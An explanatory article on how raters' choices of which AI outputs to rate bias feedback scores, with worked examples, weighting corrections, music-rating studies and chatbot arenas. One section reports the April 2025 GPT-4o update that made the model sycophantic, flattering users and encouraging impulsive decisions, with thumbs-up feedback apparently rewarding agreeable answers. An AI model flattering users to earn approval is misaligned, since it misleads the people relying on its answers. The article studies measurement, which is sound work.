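# Selection effects when human raters choose which AI outputs to evaluate

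## How choosing what to rate changes what the ratings say

Human feedback means the judgments that AI developers collect from people, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply, a score out of 100, or a choice between two replies to the same question. Developers need it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They use it to measure how well a system works and to train the next version. Records of which reply a person preferred, called preference data, serve both purposes. Red-teaming is a more adversarial way of judging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks by an international group of experts, describes a red team as a group of evaluators who look for a system's weak points and for ways to misuse it.

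A rater is anyone, paid or volunteer, who judges, labels or attacks an AI output. Raters often choose which outputs to judge, and the outputs they pick form a chosen sample. In an assigned sample, the organiser picks the outputs, usually at random. The organiser normally wants to use either kind of sample to make a claim about a larger target population, such as all of last month's conversations. A chosen sample can misrepresent that population badly even when every rater is honest and careful.

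### Ten thousand answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers in a month, of which 8,000 are good and 2,000 are bad. Users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who click always do so honestly. Irritated users are more likely to click than satisfied ones, so users rate 5% of the bad answers and only 1% of the good ones. The operator receives 100 thumbs-down and 80 thumbs-up, so the dashboard shows a score of 44% (80 out of 180), even though 80% of the answers were good.

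The 1% and the 5% are selection probabilities, also called propensities, which are the chances that a given output receives a rating. An operator who knew them could correct the score with inverse probability weighting, which counts each rated output as one divided by its selection probability. Each thumbs-up then stands for 100 good answers and each thumbs-down for 20 bad ones, which gives 8,000 good answers and 2,000 bad ones and restores the 80% score.

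The numbers are invented, but real feedback is skewed in the same way. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) write in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that users of deployed chatbots leave feedback when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks.

### Five choices

In the example, selection happens only when a user decides whether to click. Real raters make at least five separate choices, and the remedy depends on which of them distorts the ratings.

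The first choice raters make is whether to take part. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) compares this to a long-standing problem in survey research. A researcher who estimates how many American adults lack health insurance by handing out questionnaires in doctors' waiting rooms will find too few uninsured people, because insured people are more likely to be there. Similarly, a keen cyclist who is tired of cars in the bike lane is more likely than most people to sign up to label photographs of possible bike-lane violations, and also more likely to see a violation in an unclear picture. In both cases, the bias arises because taking part is correlated with the answer given.

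After joining, a rater picks a task or topic, such as a job from a list, a subject to discuss with a chatbot, or a kind of harm to probe. The rater then picks an item within that topic, perhaps the one reply out of a dozen that morning that seems worth a click. Finally, the rater decides whether to submit a verdict, and may read an answer closely and form a view without submitting one. Eckman and her co-authors collect mixed evidence on this last choice. When one experiment offered half its labellers a "don't know" button, fewer than 3% of them used it and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In another project, labellers flagged uncertainty much more often in some genres of text than in others, and the trained model performed poorly in the same genres. If those labellers had been free to skip items, the missing labels would have been concentrated in the genres where the model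 was weakest.

Finally, raters often decide when to stop. Someone who rates 500 items then counts 50 times as much as someone who rates ten. Raters' judgments may also change as they continue. In one study of offensive tweets, raters flagged fewer of the tweets that came late in the sequence, though the study's design could not show why.

Giving raters a random stream of items removes their choice of topic and item, but they can still skip items or stop. Recruiting a broader panel affects only the choice to join. Eckman and colleagues also discuss weighting, which surveys use routinely. If more women than men respond, for example, each man's answer counts for more. Weighting works only when the organiser has recorded the traits that affect both who takes part and how they rate, and some crowd workers give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy.

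Unlike a pollster, who wants to estimate a share of the population, a developer collecting labels usually wants a model that predicts labels for new material, so the bias ends up in the model's behaviour. If people who enjoy labelling are less likely than others to call a text toxic, a model trained on their labels will be less likely to call it toxic too.

### Balanced panels and unbalanced topics

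When people doubt human feedback, they usually ask who the raters are, because survey researchers have studied the choice to take part longer than any other. Which outputs the raters choose to evaluate is a separate question, and *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, covers it under its own heading.

A large dataset called PRISM shows the difference. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from around the world, including samples from Britain and the United States matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies. They chose their own subjects, but were asked to hold two conversations about anything at all, two about something that mattered to them, and two about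 something controversial.

The guidance worked. Much of the dataset is about abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and gender identity, while recipes and travel tips cluster in the unguided conversations. The model rankings changed with the subject. For example, zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided conversations, and claude-2 did the reverse. A ranking from this panel therefore holds for a particular mix of subjects, however closely the participants match the census. Reweighting the participants would hardly have helped, because identity predicted topic only weakly. After adjusting for the type of conversation, Kirk and colleagues found that 11% of the links they tested between a participant's identity and choice of topic were significant at the 99% level. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for example, and Americans asked about abortion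 more than people from any other region. But most clusters of similar prompts came from a demographic mix of people.

Whether a label is correct is a separate question from which answers get labelled. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling error into parts due to the item (an ambiguous sentence), the person (no medical training) and the occasion (tiredness). None of these parts covers answers that nobody labelled. In the 10,000-answer example, every label is right and the score is still 36 points off.

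### Why the weights are normally unknown

In that example 9,820 answers have no rating, and what we can conclude from the rest depends on why. Statisticians say that ratings are missing at random when, after accounting for what else is known about an output, its quality is unrelated to whether it was rated. If the two are still related, the ratings are missing not at random.

Suppose the 10,000 answers consist of 5,000 about cooking, 96% of them good, and 5,000 about programming, 64% of them good, so that 80% are still good overall. Users rate 1% of the cooking answers and 5% of the programming answers, whether good or bad, so the ratings are missing at random, given the topic. The operator gets 50 cooking ratings, 48 of them positive, and 250 programming ratings, 160 of them positive, which makes about 69% of all ratings positive. But the score within each topic is correct, and each topic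 makes up half the traffic, so the operator can recover the 80% by averaging 96% and 64% equally. This method, called post-stratification, estimates quality within each group and then weights each group by its true share of the traffic.

Suppose again that users rate 1% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, whatever the topic. Cooking gets 48 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, a score of 83%. Programming gets 32 and 90, a score of 26%. The average is 54%. Post-stratification has moved the estimate in the right direction but left it about 26 points too low, because the bias occurs within each topic and weighting by topic cannot correct it.

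Morandi and Viswanathan found nearly the same thing in a simulation with about 10,000 chatbot answers in 18 topic clusters. They treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, which made 62.5% of the answers good, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to respond to a bad answer as to a good one. The raw score was 26%. Inverse probability weighting with each topic's response rate raised it to 38%, still 25 points too low. When they let response rates vary only by topic, the same weighting was accurate to within a fraction of a point.

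The operator can't estimate separate response rates for good and bad answers from the ratings alone. The ratings provide two counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but there are three unknowns: the share of answers that are good, the response rate for good answers and the response rate for bad ones. Each row below fits the 10,000-answer example equally well.

| True share good | Share of good answers that users rate | Share of bad answers that users rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
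|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% | 80 | 100 |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 80 | 100 |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 80 | 100 |
| 95% | 0.84% | 20% | 80 | 100 |

Choosing between the rows requires outside information. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that users respond to roughly 7% of good answers and are about two and a half times as likely to respond to bad ones, with wide margins of error around both figures. Their estimate then rises to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72% that contains the true value. This is an improvement, but the test somewhat favors their method, because 7% is also the midpoint of the range from which their simulator drew its baseline response rates. When the simulated users were no more likely to respond to bad answers than to good ones, the same assumption put the estimate off by 12.5 points, while the raw score was off by 2.5.

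Selection is much easier to correct for when the organiser controls which outputs reach a rater. In PRISM the average participant rated 14 of the 21 models, and Kirk and colleagues could treat the other seven as missing at random because participants did not choose which models answered them. An organiser who sets the selection probabilities in advance and records them already has the weights needed for the correction.

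### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact expression for how far a sample's average lies from the population's. In words, the error equals the correlation between receiving a rating and quality, times a term that depends only on the share of the population with a rating, times the standard deviation of quality. In symbols:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

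Here ρ is the correlation, across all 10,000 answers, between having a rating and being good, each marked yes or no. The share with a rating, f, is 180 out of 10,000, or 0.018, which makes the middle term about 7.39. The standard deviation σ of a quality that is good 80% of the time is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4. The correlation is about −0.12, and the product of the three is −0.36, the gap between 80% and 44%. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample, however it was selected, without a model of user behaviour, provided the recorded verdicts are accurate.

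With a correlation of −0.12, which researchers in many fields would report as a weak association, the 180 chosen ratings are only about as accurate as 1.3 random ones. This comparison uses mean squared error, the average of the squared miss. The chosen ratings miss by 0.36, which squares to about 0.126. One answer drawn at random and graded has a mean squared error of 0.16, and two have 0.08.

More volunteers would not fix this. If a campaign made users ten times as likely to rate, so that they rated 10% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, the operator would have 800 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, and the score would still be 44%. The larger f shrinks the middle term, but the correlation grows and cancels this out. The score would only look more precise, because the textbook margin of error falls from about 7 points either way with 180 ratings to about 2 points with 1,800. The operator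 would then have more confidence in the same wrong number, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) sets out the sound intuition that a sample covering 99% of a population must be nearly right, even with some bias in how people entered it, so getting closer to 99% ought to help. It does help, but only very late. If users stay five times as likely to rate bad answers, the score stays at 44% until they have rated every bad answer and a fifth of the good ones, 3,600 ratings in all. After that, all further ratings are for good answers, and they raise the score to 67% when half of the good answers have been rated and 78% when nine-tenths have.

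Collecting more ratings can make the error larger relative to the standard error of a random sample of the same size. If the chatbot gave a million answers a month and the rating rates stayed at 1% and 5%, it would receive 18,000 ratings instead of 180. The error would still be 36 points, which is about 12 times the standard error of a random sample of 180 and about 120 times that of a random sample of 18,000. Meng's best-known case is the 2016 American presidential election, where Donald Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to report their preference to a large survey. The correlation between supporting Trump and reporting a preference was about −0.005. Meng calculates that, with this correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or some 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400.

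The correlation can't be calculated from the chosen sample alone, because everything in it has a rating and there are no unrated answers to compare it with. Pollsters can calculate it once they know the election result. A chatbot operator can instead have graders judge some answers drawn at random. Grading even 50 would give the share of good answers to within about 11 percentage points either way, which is rough but enough to reveal a score that is off by 36 points.

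### Measuring failures and finding them

Meng adds that the quality of a dataset is always relative to a purpose. So far the purpose has been to estimate prevalence, or how often something happens in the target population. The same 180 ratings are much better for discovery, which means finding out which failures can occur at all. Irritated users rate bad answers more often, which ruins the score but gives engineers 100 bad answers to study, where 180 random ratings would contain about 36. Suppose ten of the 2,000 bad answers are dangerous, and each has the same 5% chance of being rated as the other bad answers. The chance that at least one turns up in the users' chosen sample is about 40%, against 17% for a random sample of the same size.

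Software engineers also make this distinction. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish debug testing, in which the tester looks for defects, from operational testing, in which the tester runs the program on the mix of inputs it will meet in use and waits for failures. Debug testing may find more bugs if the tester guesses correctly where they are, but it can also waste effort on failures that would almost never occur in practice. Operational testing tends to find the frequent failures first. The researchers compared the methods mathematically and found cases in which each made the program more reliable than the other did, so neither is better in general.

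*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) revisits an old study of nine IBM software products, which shows that fixing the most bugs can be very different from preventing the most failures. About a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. A tester who counted bugs would rank fixing a hundred of these above fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years, even though the hundred fixes prevent 0.02 failures a year and the single fix prevents 0.2.

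Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teams traditionally supplied qualitative information about what goes wrong and how, but developers now increasingly quote an attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that worked. They argue that such a rate can't be compared with another unless the distribution of attacks it is based on is stated. If red-teamers pick their own targets and succeed in 30 attempts out of 100, the 30% describes only those attempts. Had they picked different targets, they could have gotten a different rate for the same system.

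A test that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to identify a risk does not show that the risk is low, and that the team's make-up and instructions affect coverage, the range of uses or possible failures examined. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates when a clean result is nevertheless strong evidence. It compares two hypotheses, a given rate of harm and half that rate, on a test of 520 prompts. If the higher rate is 1%, a test with no harmful output carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with exactly one. If it is 0.1%, the test with one harmful output carries 1.7 times as much evidence as the test with none. A clean result is therefore informative about common failures. But Kaur's argument requires test prompts that represent those the system will receive in deployment,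 and raters who follow their own suspicions do not produce such prompts. They can still show that a failure is possible, however rare it is, by finding one harmful output that others can reproduce.

One test can serve both aims if the tester knows how often each kind of case occurs in the test and in real use. Zhao points out that a tester can deliberately run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and still recover an unbiased failure rate by reweighting each result for the difference, which is inverse probability weighting again.

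## Ratings that users volunteer: songs and chatbot answers

The most direct way to measure how choice affects ratings is to have the same people rate some items they picked and some the organiser gave them. Researchers did this with songs in 2006.

### Songs that listeners picked and songs drawn at random

LaunchCast, a Yahoo! internet radio service, let listeners give songs one to five stars and used the ratings to decide what to play them next. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) describes a study of LaunchCast listeners who joined through a link in the player. Each participant answered 16 questions and then rated ten songs drawn at random from a fixed list of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. Yahoo! already had the ratings that the same people had volunteered for songs on the list during normal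 listening. Of the 35,786 participants, the main analysis covers the 5,400 who had volunteered at least ten such ratings. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) describes the version of the data that Yahoo! released to other researchers, which has 54,000 ratings of random songs and about 250,000 volunteered ratings, some from another 10,000 listeners.

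According to *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024), one star is the most common rating for randomly chosen songs, each higher rating is rarer than the one below it, and very few ratings are high. Among volunteered ratings, one star is still the most common, but five stars comes second. Averaging the volunteered ratings would therefore greatly overstate how much listeners like the songs. In the example of the 10,000 chatbot answers, the bias was in the opposite direction because irritated users did most of the clicking.

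A change in how people rated during the survey does not seem to explain the gap. In about 1,700 cases the same person had rated the same song both voluntarily and in the survey, and the two ratings agreed well. Marlin and colleagues also compared the two sets song by song, and for the typical song the volunteered and random ratings had clearly different distributions. Weighting each song equally would therefore not fix the average, just as weighting by topic failed for the chatbot when the bias arose within topics.

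Drawing songs at random only stops participants from choosing which songs to rate. They still chose to join, and those in the main analysis were fairly keen raters. The 1,000 songs came from those that already had at least 500 ratings, so even the random ratings provide little information about obscure songs.

When asked, 65% of the listeners said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. The table compares their answers about particular kinds of song with the rates at which songs actually received ratings, assuming that one star means "hate" and five stars means "love". Marlin and colleagues estimated these rates from the volunteered and random ratings of 400 participants.

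| Opinion of the song | Listeners who say they rate such songs "very often" | Stars | Estimated chance that such a song has a volunteered rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 78% | 1 | 1.4% |
| Don't like | 64% | 2 | 1.1% |
| Neutral | 37% | 3 | 2.7% |
| Like | 73% | 4 | 6.3% |
| Love | 94% | 5 | 22.5% |

Most listeners say they rate songs they hate very often, yet a five-star song was 16 times as likely to have a rating as a one-star song. This is probably because the survey asked about songs that listeners hear, while the estimates cover every song on the list. LaunchCast adapted to people's tastes, so it seldom played songs they would have hated. For a chatbot, this part of the problem disappears if the target population is last month's answers, since users have already received them all.

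Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, call the dip in the middle of the survey answers an apathy effect. Rating was the listeners' only control over what the station played, so they had good reason to rate songs they loved or hated and little reason to rate the rest. The researchers expect the bias to take a different form where ratings serve a different purpose for users. On YouTube, which also used stars at the time, about 90% of ratings were five stars. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer usually does little for the user who clicks it, so LaunchCast's rates are a poor guide to a chatbot's, and even the direction of the bias may differ.

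Marlin and colleagues add that the gap between the two distributions does not by itself prove that the ratings were missing not at random. Earlier ratings influenced what the station played, so the recorded ratings could in principle explain which songs users rated next. They find the case compelling because the survey answers also support it.

### What a small random sample adds

A recommender system has to predict how people would rate songs they have not rated. Marlin and colleagues trained models on about 218,000 volunteered ratings and tested them on 50,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs. A standard model, which groups listeners by taste and ignores selection, was off by 1.21 stars on average. Building the five selection probabilities from the table into the model cut the error to 0.71 stars. Estimating those probabilities took only 4,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs, ten from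 each of the 400 participants.

The researchers also let the model adjust the probabilities to fit the volunteered ratings, with the earlier estimates as a guide. It still did better than the standard model, but its result was far from 0.71 because the fitting converged on a solution in which nearly all the missing ratings were two stars.

Testing on volunteered ratings would have hidden the problem. Marlin and Zemel found that the model that ignored selection best predicted volunteered ratings held back from training, while models that allowed for selection did better on randomly chosen songs. The 2011 paper gives an extreme case in which people rate only the songs they would give five stars. A model could then learn to predict five stars every time and make no errors on such a test, even if every unrated song deserved one star.

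Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, used inverse probability weighting to train a recommender on the same Yahoo! data. They estimated the selection probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars)

Both terms in the numerator come from the volunteered ratings. The denominator is the share of all songs, rated or not, that listeners would give r stars, and estimating it requires ratings of randomly chosen songs. Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5% of theirs, about 2,700, for this. In the chatbot example, the same formula gives 44.4% × 1.8% / 80%, or 1%, which is the correct share of good answers that users rate. However, the operator can only use the formula if they already know that 80% of all answers are good.

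This method does not improve the overall score, because the weighted average reproduces the average of the random sample. The volunteered ratings are useful for finer questions, such as estimating the tastes of 15,400 listeners. A few thousand random ratings are too few for that, but the much larger volunteered set is enough once weighted. Weighting cut the mean squared error on random songs from 1.89 to 0.99.

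Schnabel and colleagues also collected their own dataset by asking 290 paid online workers to browse a web shop with 300 coats and find the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. This time the researchers estimated selection probabilities from traits such as the shopper's age group and the coat's colour, and used the random ratings only for testing. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.20 to 1.09, or 9%, compared with 48% for the songs.

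Their method for the coats assumes that, given those traits, how much a shopper likes a coat doesn't affect whether the coat gets a rating. This assumption is doubtful when shoppers are looking for their favourite, and its failure may explain why the gain was small, although the datasets differ in many other ways. Checking whether the weights helped required the random ratings. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) reports that testing a model on ratings of coats the shoppers chose still gives results far from the random benchmark.

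A biased test can also make the worse system look better. Schnabel and colleagues took a set of movie ratings, filled in the missing ones with a model, and treated the completed set as the truth. They then revealed 5% of it in a pattern that favoured well-liked movies. One artificial recommender predicted five stars for some one-star movies, and another made the same number of mistakes on four-star movies. The first had about four times the average error (0.102 stars against 0.026). On the revealed ratings, its error was much lower than the second's (0.011 against 0.173), because few of the one-star movies it got wrong had a visible rating. Weighting by the known selection probabilities recovered the correct errors.

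Weighting can let a few unusual ratings swing the result, because a rating with a selection probability of one in a thousand counts a thousand times. Weighting also can't correct for outputs that have no chance of being rated. For example, if a company offers its model through an app with no feedback button, it can't use thumbs ratings from elsewhere to learn about that app's users unless it assumes that they resemble the users who have a button.

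### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down on AI assistants

Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco try to correct chatbot feedback without a random sample. Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts prompts with similar numbers into topics. For each topic, the operator calculates a feedback rate (ratings divided by answers) and a score (thumbs-up divided by ratings). A statistical model pulls the scores of topics with few ratings toward the average, and post-stratification then combines the topic scores, as in the cooking and programming example.

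Morandi and Viswanathan ran their test with simulated users. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four AI answers to each prompt and a GPT-4 score for each answer, and counted answers that scored 7 or more out of 10 as good. The simulated users rated between 2% and 12% of good answers, depending on the topic, and were more likely to rate bad ones. The clustering algorithm could not place 49% of the answers in any topic, so the researchers dropped them. In a real deployment, dropping these answers would leave the operator with no estimate for the most unusual requests.

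They repeated the test with stronger and weaker bias. The table gives the errors of three estimates in percentage points. The last column is for the previous section's model that starts from assumed response rates for good and bad answers.

| Highest ratio of response rates, bad to good | Raw score | Weighted by topic | With assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
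| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, the raw score is off by 25 to 43 points over this range, but the paper's results start at 2.5. With the assumed response rates, the error stays between 4 and 13 points.

Morandi and Viswanathan cite a production system with a raw score of 34% and a "recovered true quality" of 83%. Their source is a 2025 defensive publication, a filing that puts an invention on record so that others cannot patent it, which Morandi co-wrote about the same method. The word "recovered" suggests that the 83% is the method's estimate, not the result of grading a random sample. If both figures are right, users of that system were about 9.5 times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, far above the 2.5 times assumed in the model.

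They also use the filing's figures for how often people leave feedback, which are 0.5% to 5% of interactions, with rates 10 to 30 times as high for some kinds of conversation as for others. The simulated users left feedback more often, rating 16.7% of the answers in the test with a ratio of up to ten.

### Same ratings, different scores

Morandi and Viswanathan also tried four models without outside knowledge of response rates. In the same test, where the true score was 62.5%, the models' estimates were off by 22 to 33 points. A model that assumed equal response rates for good and bad answers within each topic estimated 36%. A model with separate rates for good and bad answers, but the same rates in every topic, estimated 85%. Letting those rates vary by topic gave 30%, and a model with no topics gave 37%.

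How well the models fit is better evidence that a fifth would fail than the fact that four were wrong. When Morandi and Viswanathan scored four of their models on predicting the counts for topics left out of the fitting, three did almost equally well, but their estimates of the quality were 30%, 36% and 55%. An operator could not have chosen between those three by looking at the ratings. This is because, as with the four-row table in the previous section, each topic supplies two counts but has three unknowns, so adding topics adds more unknowns than counts.

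An operator can get around this by assuming that response rates are the same in every topic. In the earlier example, cooking had 48 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, and programming had 32 and 90, with 5,000 answers each. If each thumbs-up stands for *x* good answers and each thumbs-down for *y* bad ones, then:

48*x* + 10*y* = 5,000

32*x* + 90*y* = 5,000

The only solution is *x* = 100 and *y* = 20, which gives 8,000 good answers, the correct number. But if people who ask about programming are a fifth more likely to click, whatever they think of the answer, programming gets about 38 thumbs-up and 108 thumbs-down, and the same calculation gives an overall score of 88%. If they are a fifth less likely to click, it gives 72%. The true score is 80% in both cases. The model that arrived at 85% assumed that response rates did not vary by topic, but in the simulation they did.

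The remaining option is to use outside knowledge of the response rates, which an operator's dashboard doesn't show. If 5% of all answers get a thumbs-up, it could be that half the answers are good and users rate 10% of the good ones, or that a quarter are good and users rate 20% of those. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming, for this step only, that about half the answers are good. They argue that this is not circular, because the model allows wide margins around the resulting rates.

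The margins widen the final interval, but the assumption still fixes the starting estimate. With 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down for 10,000 answers, the shortcut gives a response rate of 1.6% for good answers. Dividing 80 by 1.6% gives 5,000 good answers, or 50%. Any other pair of counts would also give 50%, so a very good chatbot and a very bad one would start from the same estimate.

The model's intervals reflect this uncertainty. Morandi and Viswanathan reran the simulation 50 times, and the 95% interval contained the true score every time. But the interval was typically 40 points wide, even with well over a thousand ratings. Grading about 23 randomly drawn answers would give an interval of similar width without assuming anything about who clicks. The model that assumed equal response within topics gave intervals only 6 points wide, and none of the 50 contained the true score.

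### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

All these corrections assume that a thumbs-up means the answer was good. OpenAI had trouble with that assumption in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

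OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the models to earn higher scores. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings.

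The account also leaves open which users clicked. If most users like agreeable answers, ratings from every user on every answer would still have rewarded flattery. If users who like flattery are more likely to click thumbs-up, the clicks exaggerated how popular it was. Weighting the ratings could help correct that exaggeration, but it would not help if most users do like agreeable answers.

The update may also have appealed to users who don't click thumbs up or down, though the evidence is weak. OpenAI tested it on a small number of users before release, and the results looked good on measures that included usage as well as thumbs ratings. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It did not publish what share of users left feedback or what kinds of conversation they rated.

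The Yahoo! design could separate the two explanations. OpenAI could ask a random sample of users to rate randomly chosen answers from their own conversations, then compare the results with the thumbs those users had volunteered. If agreeable answers scored equally well in both sets of ratings, the problem would be what users like, and OpenAI would need a different judge of quality, such as trained graders.

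## Public arenas where visitors write the prompts and decide whether to vote

In an arena, people compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, rather than deciding whether a single answer deserves a thumbs-up. The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a free website that researchers from Berkeley and other American universities opened in April 2023.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors type any prompt they like and two anonymous language models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models, then vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which stops people from voting for a brand and gives curious visitors a reason to vote.

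Visitors decide whether to come, what to ask, how long to continue and whether to vote, but the platform chooses which two models answer and so knows the probability of every pairing. Arena pairs closely matched models more often because it takes more votes to tell them apart. Chiang and colleagues correct for this uneven sampling with inverse probability weighting, using the known pairing probabilities. The same weights can't correct for visitors' choices, because the platform doesn't know the probabilities of those choices.

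### From votes to a ranking

Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single score. If models A and B have scores *a* and *b*, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. If A wins 58% of its votes against B, the gap between their scores is ln(0.58 / 0.42), or 0.32. Leaderboards usually convert scores to the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, the gap is 56 points. With many models, software searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

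The scores also allow comparisons between models that voters never compared directly. If A beats B two times out of three, and B beats C two times out of three, the scores predict that A will beat C four times out of five. That prediction can fail if voters compared the pairs on different kinds of prompts, because a single score can't show that a model is good at coding and bad at conversation.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) point out in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* that Arena's data reflect two decisions by users, to visit the site and to vote. But skipped votes distort the results less than skipped thumbs ratings do. Suppose 100 visitors compare A and B, and 60 of them prefer A. If half of each group votes, A still gets 60% of the votes, 30 to 20. Visitors who leave because both answers were poor reduce the number of votes without favouring either model.

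The ranking goes wrong if people who prefer one model's answers are more likely to vote. Suppose 60 visitors prefer A and 40 prefer B. If half of the first group and three-quarters of the second vote, the result is a 30–30 draw. Loyalty to a company can't easily cause this while the models' names are hidden, but other differences between visitors could. For example, visitors who like short answers may also be in more of a hurry, and so more likely to leave without voting.

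### The same preferences in a different order

The choice of prompt can change a ranking even if everyone votes and nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 1,000 visitors each compare models A and B once. 70% of them prefer A's answers to coding questions, and 40% prefer A's answers to everyday questions. The kind of question a visitor asks is unrelated to which model they prefer for either kind.

| Visitors who ask about coding | Visitors who ask everyday questions | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's lead in Elo points |
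|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 420 + 160 = 580 | 420 | 56 |
| 400 | 600 | 280 + 240 = 520 | 480 | 14 |
| 200 | 800 | 140 + 320 = 460 | 540 | −28 |

A leads when more than a third of visitors ask about coding, and B leads when fewer do. Each ranking is correct for its own mix of prompts.

Post-stratification works here if the platform records the type of prompt. A company whose staff ask about coding 10% of the time can weight the coding win rate at 10% and the other at 90%, which gives A an overall win rate of 43% and makes B the better choice. But the arena's coding prompts also have to resemble the company's own. A win rate on short programming puzzles may be a poor predictor of performance on a large existing codebase.

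Chiang and colleagues measured how much a lead can vary by topic. They took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming and 53% on movie recommendations, or leads of about 585 and 23 Elo points. GPT-4 was ahead on every topic tested, so no mix of them would have reversed the order. A change in the mix can more easily reverse the order of closely matched models, such as the PRISM models whose positions depended on whether the subject was controversial.

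The mix of prompts on Arena has changed a great deal. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, calculate that prompts in other languages rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Chinese prompts reached 16% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6% by January 2025. Russian prompts rose from 1% to 16% between April 2023 and December 2024. The share of mathematics and coding prompts also grew.

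A changing mix of tasks is a particular problem when a platform retires old models. Singh and colleagues simulated comparisons among four models on two kinds of task. Most comparisons used the first task early on and the second task later. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Removing D halfway through produced a completely different final ranking from keeping all four models. B's early wins over D still counted, but the two were not compared later, when most comparisons used the task on which D was stronger.

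*The Leaderboard Illusion* is mainly about a separate problem on the developers' side. A few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

### Who comes and what they hold back

Chiang and colleagues expected most of Arena's users to be hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Voting rose sharply whenever the site added models or updated the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues also describe an audience that leans towards software developers and likes puzzles such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". They cite an analysis of 33,000 Arena conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

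The French government runs its own arena, compar:IA, partly because public datasets contain few human preferences in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (*compar:IA*, 2026) report that the site collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between its launch in October 2024 and February 2026. About 89% of the data is in French. One vote can cover a conversation with several prompts, so these totals don't show how many conversations ended without a vote.

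Science, technology and education make up 32% of the topics, and the team suspects this is because many schools and universities use the site. Pix, a national platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. The organisers can therefore change the mix of prompts by promoting the site to a new audience. If homework questions come to dominate, the ranking may change even if the models and people's tastes stay the same.

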